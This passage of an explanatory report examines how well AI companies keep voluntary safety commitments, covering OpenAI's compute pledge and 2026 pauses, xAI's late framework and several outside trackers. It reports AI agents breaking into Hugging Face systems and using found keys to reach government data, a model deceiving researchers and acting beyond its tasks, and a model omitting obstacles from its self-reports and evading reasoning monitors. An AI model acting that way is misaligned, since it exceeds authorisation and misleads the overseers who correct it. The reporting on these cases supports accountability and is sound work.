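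The accounts agree on the central claim, that the team got far less than 20%, but most of them are anonymous, and the two groups of sources may overlap. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity, but their accounts are still hard to check. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. Leike spoke on the record, writing when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and it disputed the researchers' belief, reported by The New Yorker, that the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money.

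Leike told The New Yorker that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he was right, some researchers stayed at OpenAI because they were relying on its plans.

In July 2024, a group of US senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment of computing resources to safety, as DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years. He said it had always meant this to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team.

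Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI had promised the compute to an effort, which a company can move from one group to another. But the effort in the 2023 announcement was the control of superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than safety. The new wording also dropped "secured to date". Read literally, the new promise is larger, since 20% of all the compute OpenAI has in each year comes to 300 units in the example. But it is also far easier to meet, because much ordinary work counts as safety.

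In its August 2026 blog post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its AI agents for misbehaviour adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored work. OpenAI could, for example, count all of that additional compute towards its restated promise. Monitoring is plainly safety work that OpenAI needs, but it is not what the Superalignment team was asking for in 2023.

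thezvi calls the original promise "massively broken". For the Superalignment team, the evidence supports that on either of the first two readings. The restated promise is a different matter. To check it, outsiders would need a breakdown of OpenAI's compute and a definition of safety work, so its status is unknown. The original four years also run until July 2027, which leaves OpenAI some time to make up the shortfall if it wants to.

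### Two promises with dates

A promise is easier to check when it includes a date. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let writers, artists and other rights holders tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train models on them. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025," it wrote.

The tool was not ready when 2025 began, so OpenAI missed its date if "by 2025" is read strictly as before 1 January. Some people would use the phrase to mean at some point during the year, but no launch is known from later in 2025 either. The company could fairly answer that a goal is not a promise. But it had announced the tool while authors and publishers were suing it for copying their work, and a rights holder deciding whether to sue might well have waited for the tool. Delay also has a lasting effect, because opting out does not remove a book from a model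 that has already been trained on it.

The other case is xAI, which had committed under the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, by about 10 May. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed Anthropic's website change, pointed out that the date had passed with no new version. xAI published its finished framework on 20 August, a little over three months late.

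xAI missed its deadline but did produce the finished document it had promised, so recording the outcome as simply "kept" or "broken" would be misleading. The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, on 9 July, after the deadline but before the framework was finished. Someone who checked only in September whether the framework existed would have missed this.

Both companies set their own deadlines. xAI's was easier to check because the company had promised to publish a document within a stated number of months, so anyone could see whether it did so on time.

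### Altman's testimony in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Not everything he said was a commitment, though people sometimes quote it that way. He made several kinds of statement, and they need different checks.

Some of these statements were claims of fact rather than promises. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. That fits the dates the company has given, which are August 2022 for the end of training and March 2023 for the release. Microsoft gave some users an early version sooner. It at first disputed that its Bing tests had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged small tests with a forerunner of the model. A claim of fact is already true or false when it is made, and a witness who knowingly misleads Congress can face penalties that don't apply to changing plans later.

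Other statements were opinions about policy. Altman suggested a new agency that would license the most powerful AI models, and he supported independent audits. Two years later he warned another Senate committee against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. He had not promised the first committee that his view would stay the same, or that OpenAI would act as if a licensing law existed, though critics can call the change a reversal.

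Senators also asked for promises they did not get. Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit to not training models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He answered with an opinion, that creators deserve control over how others use their work, but did not make the commitment. OpenAI announced Media Manager a year later. Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run advertisements, and Altman said he "wouldn't say never", though he liked the subscription model. OpenAI therefore broke no promise to Booker when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

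Altman's statement about GPT-5 came closest to a promise with a date. Many people at the time, including some who had signed an open letter that spring, wanted a six-month halt to the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and that OpenAI had no plans to do so in the next six months, a period that ended on 16 November 2023. He was stating a fact and a plan rather than making a promise, but senators could reasonably have taken some comfort from it.

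Later events are consistent with Altman having kept to the plan. Just before the six months were up, he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, which could equally have meant training the model or preparing for it by collecting data and designing it. In May 2024, the company announced that it had "recently begun" to train its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. These dates suggest that the main training run started long after the six months ended. But only OpenAI knows when it began smaller runs, or which of them it would count as training "what will be GPT-5". A company usually names a model late in its development, so it could train a strong model during such a period and later decide to call it something else.

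### The letter after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and staff had considered telling the police. The company decided not to because it did not see a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, Canadian ministers demanded an explanation.

OpenAI replied by letter before the end of the month. It promised to refer users to the police more readily, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and get better at catching banned users who return under a new account, as the shooter had done. It also told the ministers that it would have reported the account under its newer criteria.

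The direct contact is the easiest of these to verify, because the police can confirm that they have one. OpenAI's own account shows that it changed its referral criteria, but it doesn't show how staff apply them. OpenAI could publish how many Canadian accounts it reports to the police each quarter, with figures from before the shooting for comparison. A rise would be fairly good evidence, although some of it might come from user growth. "Better" detection of returning users is even harder to verify, because a company can't count the ones it misses. Without evidence of this kind, the promises about referrals and detection have the status "unknown".

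The ministers are better placed than most recipients to follow up on a promise. They have a letter addressed to them, can ask for progress reports, and can propose legislation if the answers are poor.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI made its most consequential public statements of 2026 about when it would stop training or releasing models. At about the same time, OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra, and early evidence suggested that it might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 7 August, the company said it was slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

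Over the next two months OpenAI announced several different halts, which are easy to confuse. Some concerned *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| Announced | What OpenAI stopped | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Nothing further: the pause lasted two weeks |
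| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended |
| 18 August | Many other Astra training and testing jobs | Moving each job to a more secure environment |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing: OpenAI cancelled it |

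OpenAI described the first three in its August post. It did not give a date for restarting the largest run, or say how much evidence of alignment would be enough. Without either, an outsider cannot tell whether a restart met the condition. But there are reasons to leave both open. A company that sets a date is under pressure to restart then even if the work is unfinished, and a numerical threshold could measure the wrong thing.

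The same post also contained some ordinary commitments of varying strength. OpenAI wrote that it "will publish" a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in the coming weeks, that it planned to share more of its alignment research, and that it intended to involve external organisations. Only the first is clearly a promise. OpenAI appears to have kept it, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, linked to coverage of such a report at the end of October.

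OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, while its largest training run was, as far as it had told anyone, still on hold. The release was consistent with the hold, which applied to a future training run and not to finished models. But in a letter published on 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that OpenAI itself had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to trying to evade monitoring. He asked why the company had released it only weeks after catching its agents in a rogue operation.

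OpenAI had published a case for the release. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It had also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. The simulation result is relevant evidence, but it came from the company's own tests. It is also less reassuring if Astra is better than Sol at hiding misbehaviour, because a monitor would then miss more of it.

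The second pause came within weeks. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys and used them to access Department of Education data, though all the data they collected was public. Hours later the company stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It added that it expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

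The promise is weaker than "only when" suggests, because OpenAI judges its own confidence and one extra safeguard of any kind would meet the other condition. The company could break this promise only by resuming while privately doubting its safeguards, and nobody outside would know. OpenAI could easily have written a stronger version, such as a promise to resume training once a named outside body has tested the new safeguards and published its findings.

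Three days later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026). The model had fallen short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

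The cancellation counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to scrap a flagship model weeks before its launch. But OpenAI had not told the public what standard the model had to meet, so the cancellation is better evidence of how the company makes decisions than of whether it keeps promises.

Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to get firmer commitments by letter. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web (2026) described OpenAI's answer to his 23 questions as partial. OpenAI explained that automated alerts page its staff, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but it did not send the logs Casar had asked for. Casar's office published his verdict, "Your response was insufficient", and he gave Anthropic the same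 verdict on its reply to a similar request.

The 30-minute rule is specific enough that someone with the logs could check whether staff paused the activity in time after each alert. Casar didn't have the logs, so he couldn't tell whether staff followed the rule. In his follow-up letter, he also complained that OpenAI had not said whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence. No honest company could guarantee that, so the silence is understandable, but OpenAI could have promised something less absolute, such as telling Congress about any similar incident within a set number of days.

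On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked OpenAI to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The end of the pause would then have depended on something others could observe instead of on the company's own confidence.

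OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, is dated 17 November, four days after the lawmakers' deadline and less than eight weeks after the second pause began. This appears to be the sort of release that the lawmakers had asked the company to put off, but it did not by itself break a promise to them. The condition OpenAI had stated in September concerned its own confidence in its safeguards and did not mention independent oversight.

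Only OpenAI has the facts needed to determine whether the release was consistent with the pause. The lawmakers wrote on 29 October that the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. If that was accurate, within 19 days OpenAI either lifted at least part of the pause or released a model that it had mostly trained and tested before the pause began. The lawmakers may also have described the pause too broadly. Three days before their letter, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, so its work on releases had not stopped altogether. That would be consistent with a pause on the most capable models if Terra was not one of them.

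OpenAI did report additional safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the system card by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the company as writing that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the new models and had strengthened its internal security. If OpenAI was confident in those safeguards, it met its September condition.

The evidence on alignment is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its own work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good scores harder to trust. Mowshowitz expects alignment to get harder and these tests to become more misleading, so he sees similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI deserves credit for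 publishing unfavorable results. The August condition for the largest training run was "more evidence of alignment". If that run went ahead and contributed to this model, these results make it hard to see what that evidence was.

Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. The system card's main comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, not with the cancelled model. GPT-6.2 Astra might be a separate model, or it might be GPT-6.1 Astra after more training. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch announcement, simply calls it "our new frontier model". Fixing a model and then releasing it would be reasonable, but a tracker that files the September decision under the name "GPT-6.1 Astra" would show the decision as upheld in either case. To follow the decision properly, the tracker would need information on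 which training runs went into each model and how both did on the tests of staying within scope and authorisation.

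## Who tracks voluntary commitments, and what have they found?

Only a few people and small organisations regularly check whether AI companies keep their promises. Some keep lists of what companies have promised, or watch company documents for changes. Others score companies against the text of a pledge, or write to the companies and ask what they have done. These methods draw on different evidence, so two trackers can disagree about the same company in the same year without either having made a mistake.

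### Lists and monitors

The simplest method is to list the promises in one place. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who runs AI Lab Watch, made a page of companies' commitments relevant to safety and extreme risks, and any others he thought notable, and asked readers for missing ones. He kept it separate from his scorecard of companies' safety practices. When he announced the page, he also listed worthwhile commitments that no company had made.

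A page like this preserves exact wording, which people needed when they argued about Anthropic and the capability frontier. But it becomes a tracker only if someone goes back to check each entry, which takes far more work than compiling the list. Stein-Perlman said he intended to keep the page up to date, but it seems to have lapsed. In a later forum discussion, someone who appears to be Stein-Perlman wrote that they still followed companies' promises but had no current page. AI Lab Watch was an unfunded, one-person project, which would be enough to explain the lapse. The commenter also thought tracking compliance was overrated, because most commitments are so weak or vague that a company can comply with them and still be unsafe.

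Stein-Perlman had also asked the companies directly. Some questions were about existing promises, such as whether a company had committed to share its models with the UK's AI Safety Institute before release. In others he asked for new promises, such as not using agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company. After a week he had one reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. An Anthropic employee later sent corrections and two pieces of information that had not been public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then.

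The silence shows little. Stein-Perlman had not expected answers within a week and said he wasn't trying to shame anyone. One reader pointed out that a company would be unwise to answer some of the questions in writing without consulting its lawyers.

Monitors record when a company changes the wording of its published documents and when it seems to act against them. The Midas Project runs a monitor called Watchtower, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what the group found in early 2026 and before. Watchtower mostly follows formal policies. But Gallagher points out that the major American companies promised world leaders at Seoul to keep to their safety frameworks, so a company that breaks its framework may also be breaking an informal commitment.

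In the clearest of these cases, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model can act on its own. Unless the framework exempted coding models, the release broke xAI's rule. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

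In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which has also alleged a breach of SB 53, reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

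Google's case is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had conducted further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may have complied if the framework requires only that it run the tests and the spokesperson's second answer is accurate. Outsiders haven't seen the tests, so the status is "unknown", although Gallagher files the case under "Evading the rules".

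In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Monitors are most useful when a company changes a public page, as Anthropic did, because anyone who saved the old version can compare it with the new one. They are much less useful when only the company has the evidence, as with Google's tests.

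### Scoring the White House signatories

Journalists made early attempts to check the 2023 White House commitments as a whole a year after they were made. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relied more on outside observers, including Stein-Perlman, who judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly.

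Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but they excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do things it is supposed to refuse. Stein-Perlman thought the promise in the White House text was vague enough for these programmes to count. He judged OpenAI more harshly because its programme excluded all problems with its models. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the text specifically mentions. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which one could consider a precursor to self-copying.

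Wang and colleagues later checked much more systematically. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the pledge and scored each of the 16 signatories 0 or 1 on each indicator. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published and that they had gathered by 31 December 2024. They collected each company's main documents by hand, used an AI search tool to look for more, and reviewed what it found.

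They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer, since each company decides what it publishes, and it also lets readers look up the evidence. But it means they counted a company's own description of its work and ignored credible complaints about it. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, even though a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week.

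The average score was 53%, although it is 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 equally weighted indicators (83%). Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13%): it belonged to a forum for sharing information, reported its model's capabilities, and did some work on AI safety and on privacy. However, Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed over 15 months before it.

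The averages for the eight commitments vary widely.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

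The paper gives two figures for model weights because it is inconsistent about one company, Palantir. In the abstract, the average is 17% and 11 companies, including Palantir, score zero. In the detailed results, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Palantir's three points account for the whole difference, raising the total from eight to 11 out of 48 (three indicators for each of 16 companies). The commitment has the lowest average either way, but the discrepancy shows how much a figure like this can depend on how the researchers read one company's documents.

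The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly artificial, because several companies got full credit for making no models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero. The researchers did not make the same allowance for model weights. A company that largely does not develop models could score zero for publishing nothing about how it guards its weights, even though it has few to guard.

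The overall average also counts each indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as outsiders' reports of flaws, with two. If each commitment counted equally, the average would be 49%.

#### Reading a zero

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so OpenAI's 83% does not show that the company broke 17% of its promises. One of the five indicators on which it scored zero was a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak model weights. OpenAI may well have had such a programme without disclosing it.

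The zeros for public reporting are the best place in the data to look for broken promises. The companies had promised to publish this information, so if nobody can find a company's report on its model's limitations, that's fairly good evidence that it did not keep the promise. OpenAI missed two of the seven reporting indicators, on limitations and on appropriate uses. Across all 16 companies, 40 of the 112 scores for this commitment were zeros. Some of these zeros may be unfair, since a company with no model covered by the pledge had nothing to report on, and the researchers may have missed documents that companies had buried or taken down.

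A score of 1 can also mean less than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government because they had signed memoranda that allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test their models. The memoranda show that the institute could get access, but not what the companies told it. OpenAI also got full marks on bug bounties, contrary to Stein-Perlman's verdict that summer. The company may have widened its programme in the meantime, or the researchers may have applied a lower standard.

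#### Did the pledge change anything?

Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Early signatories also scored higher, with the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaging 69% and the eight that joined that September averaging 45%. These are largely the same finding, because the forum's six members are the seven original signatories without Inflection, which scored 37%. The data therefore can't separate the effect of joining the forum from that of signing early. Both gaps may simply reflect that the higher-scoring companies are large AI developers with more staff to write documents. Membership also raised scores directly, since it was the main way to earn one of the information-sharing points.

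The study can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own practices before they signed. All 16 reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model has good reason to do that anyway. Some of the evidence could also be older than the promise it supports, by up to a year and a half in Apple's case, because the search tool's instructions covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023". The scores stop at the end of 2024, so they cover none of the models released since.

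Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges. One is to set specific goals and standards of evidence. Another is to fit commitments to each company, or to its role in the industry, so that a company that only uses other firms' models doesn't have to promise to protect model weights. As an example, they cite a 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse images, which set different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different platforms.

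Their third recommendation is that pledges should make public verification possible, for example by requiring each company to report, six months after signing, what it did about every commitment. If companies also had to say which practices were new, the reports could help show what the pledge changed. A standard format would work best, because companies tend to judge themselves generously. Meta, for instance, counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise to share information with other companies and governments. The researchers gave it no credit for this under information sharing, because they required sharing beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken on each, but noted that such a page does not prove that a company met its commitments.

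### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, gives a more favourable impression. By its count, ten of the original 16 had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published none.

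The two counts are compatible, because METR recorded whether a document existed while The Midas Project also judged its content. The Midas Project judged that Meta and xAI fell short even though both had published frameworks. It found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Some frameworks also made commitments conditional. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. One critic asked whether a policy with such disclaimers fulfils the Seoul commitment.

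People can reasonably disagree about the grades, and the person who built the tracker warned readers not to take them too seriously, calling them one opinionated take. There is less room to disagree about companies that had published nothing by the deadline. They had promised to publish, so "broken" is a fair status. These companies do not seem to have caught up quickly. In its December 2025 comparison of frameworks, METR listed the same twelve companies as in early 2025, the original ten plus Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the pledge later.

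### Asking the signatories of an elections accord

Most promises don't produce a single document that a tracker can look for, so the tracker may have to rely on companies' own reports. In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections at a security conference in Munich. Their eight commitments included detecting such content on their platforms, working together against it, and being open with the public about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed how well they had followed through.

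The center drew on the companies' answers to Senator Warner, their updates on the accord's website, and their replies to its own emails. It sent the emails on 18 December 2024 and asked about each numbered commitment. It also asked companies that had signed the White House pledge about their commitments under that pledge. The center gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", but January 16 was a Thursday, and the chip designer Arm wrote back to ask which day it meant.

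Few of the published replies follow the format. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered the same day by pointing to an update on its website. Google went through the White House commitments by number, but for the elections accord it referred the center to a report it had already made. Amazon (2025) replied 12 days late with a general account of its work on responsible AI, including red-teaming and watermarks, but did not mention elections.

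About 85% of the signatories had given Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the center, and fewer than half had supplied an update for the accord's website. Six companies (ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok) reported in all three ways. Companies that reported typically covered only some of the commitments, about two thirds on average.

The center then rated each company's progress on each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". It based the rating on the company's best answer from any of the three reports and took every claim at face value. Many answers still received only a partial rating because they gave so little detail. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without describing anything they did. Google, by contrast, mentioned a €25 million contribution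 to a fund for fact-checkers, which someone could confirm with the fund.

These ratings mainly measure how well companies reported on themselves, so a company with a good communications team could get high marks for modest work. The lowest rating also combines companies that reported making no progress, which is close to admitting a broken promise, with companies that reported nothing, whose status is "unknown". The center handled irrelevant commitments better than Wang and colleagues, though, by marking them "not applicable". For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

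### A pledge with reporting built in

A newer Canadian pledge includes a promise to track and report. On 3 September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced five principles for building data centres. The 23 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Riehl (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada’s new data centre framework*.

Signatories to *Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) undertake to bring lasting benefits to local communities and the country, avoid shifting electricity costs to households, and minimise water use. The fourth principle requires them to give local people clear information about a project's effects and to "track and report on material commitments over time" with figures that others can verify independently.

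This goes further than most of the White House commitments did. But the principle does not specify who will verify the figures, when the reports are due or what counts as "material", and it exempts confidential commercial information. The signatories' statements for the announcement don't fill these gaps. Those from Amazon, Anthropic and Cohere, for example, praise responsible development but give no figures or dates. CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026) reports that Dru Jay, head of the advocacy group Council of Canadians, told reporters that as far as he could tell, companies would face no federal consequences for breaking their commitments.

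Eight weeks after the launch, the environmental news site DeSmog published a critical check by Anderson (2026), in *Canada’s 'Responsible' Data Centre Principles Have a Credibility Problem*. Much of the evidence concerns secrecy in the United States:

- In late September, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, began looking into whether Amazon, Google and Meta had used confidentiality agreements to stop local officials from discussing data centres with residents.
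- In Oregon, Google had fought a newspaper in court for over a year to keep one data centre's water use secret. The centre turned out to be using a quarter of the city's water.
- In Louisiana, a Meta subsidiary had persuaded the governor to sign a confidentiality agreement about a $50 billion data centre campus.

These are good reasons to doubt that the companies will be open in Canada, but they are not breaches of the Canadian pledge, because they concern projects in another country and the Oregon dispute ended years before anyone signed. A better test will be projects such as Meta's planned data centre in Alberta, which would be Canada's largest. Once Meta has to seek local approval, people there can see whether it provides figures for power and water use that someone else can verify. Until a project reaches that stage, the reporting promise is "pending".

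### Company safety indexes

Some organisations grade AI companies on safety in general, and readers may take the grades as a measure of how well the companies keep their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the newest grades in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

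The index covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing. None is about keeping promises, but the experts discuss promises in their comments. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

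The three companies at the top of the ranking are also among the four that the experts criticised for retreating from their promises. These findings are consistent, because a company that promises nothing, tests little and publishes even less will fail a safety index without ever breaking a promise. A company that publishes a strict framework, follows most of it and later removes the hardest part will get a better grade, and may well be safer, even though it has withdrawn a promise. An index is a reasonable guide to which companies take more precautions, but judging whether a company keeps its word requires a record of individual promises. *OpenAI Report Card* comes closer to such a record because it goes through the terms of one agreement, though it covers only one company.

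### Promises that nobody lists

None of these trackers samples private promises. The White House study, the Seoul tracker and the Brennan Center's check each started from a public text with known signatories, and Watchtower tracks published policies. Stein-Perlman asked companies about a possible private commitment to the UK's AI Safety Institute but got no answer.

A company may take more care over promises that journalists and senators can read, which would probably make its record of keeping private promises worse. But private promises are often narrower and made to a partner who would notice a breach and could retaliate, so that record might equally be better.

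Even if a company has a very good record on its public promises, outsiders can't tell what share of all its promises it has kept. Suppose a company has kept 40 of its 50 public promises and has made another 100 in meetings and emails that no tracker has seen. Its overall rate could be anywhere from 27%, if it broke all the private promises, to 93%, if it kept them all. In practice, outsiders don't know how many private promises there are, so they couldn't calculate even this range.

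## How do companies and recipients lose track of a promise?

A promise that no tracker lists lasts only as long as the company or the recipient remembers it. That depends on *institutional memory*, an organisation's ability to know what it promised after the people involved have left. This is hard for AI companies because they grow fast, reorganise often and lose senior staff to rivals. When a company doesn't act on a promise, the recipient can't tell whether it forgot or chose not to act.

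### Forgetting, reinterpreting and deciding

Suppose a company promises a testing institute two weeks of access to each flagship model, then releases a new model without giving the institute access. The staff who planned the release may never have heard of the promise. They may have known about it but thought "flagship" didn't cover this model. Or they may have agreed that the promise applied and gone ahead anyway because a rival was about to launch. The institute needs to know which happened, because a reminder would fix the first problem and clearer wording would fix the second, but neither would help with the third.

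| Explanation | Company records from before the release | Likely response to a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No mention of the promise in the release plan | An apology and prompt access |
| Reinterpreting | A note that the promise does not cover this model | A defence of that reading |
| Deciding | Messages weighing the promise against its cost | Reasons, a request for a waiver, or silence |

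Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records unless a court orders their disclosure or an employee leaks them, so reminding the company of its promise is often the only way to test whether it forgot. A company that chose to break its promise can still apologise as if it had forgotten, but a second release without the promised access would be much harder to explain.

The pattern of a company's lapses could also help show whether it forgot its promises or chose to break them. Suppose it made ten promises, five hard to keep and five easy, and missed four, all of them hard. If it had forgotten four promises at random, all four would be hard ones only about 2% of the time (5 of the 210 possible sets of four). But this overstates the evidence that the lapses were deliberate, because many easy promises are to do things the company would have done anyway, so it keeps them even after forgetting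 them. A fairer comparison would use easy promises that still need a deliberate act, such as sending the institute a short report every March.

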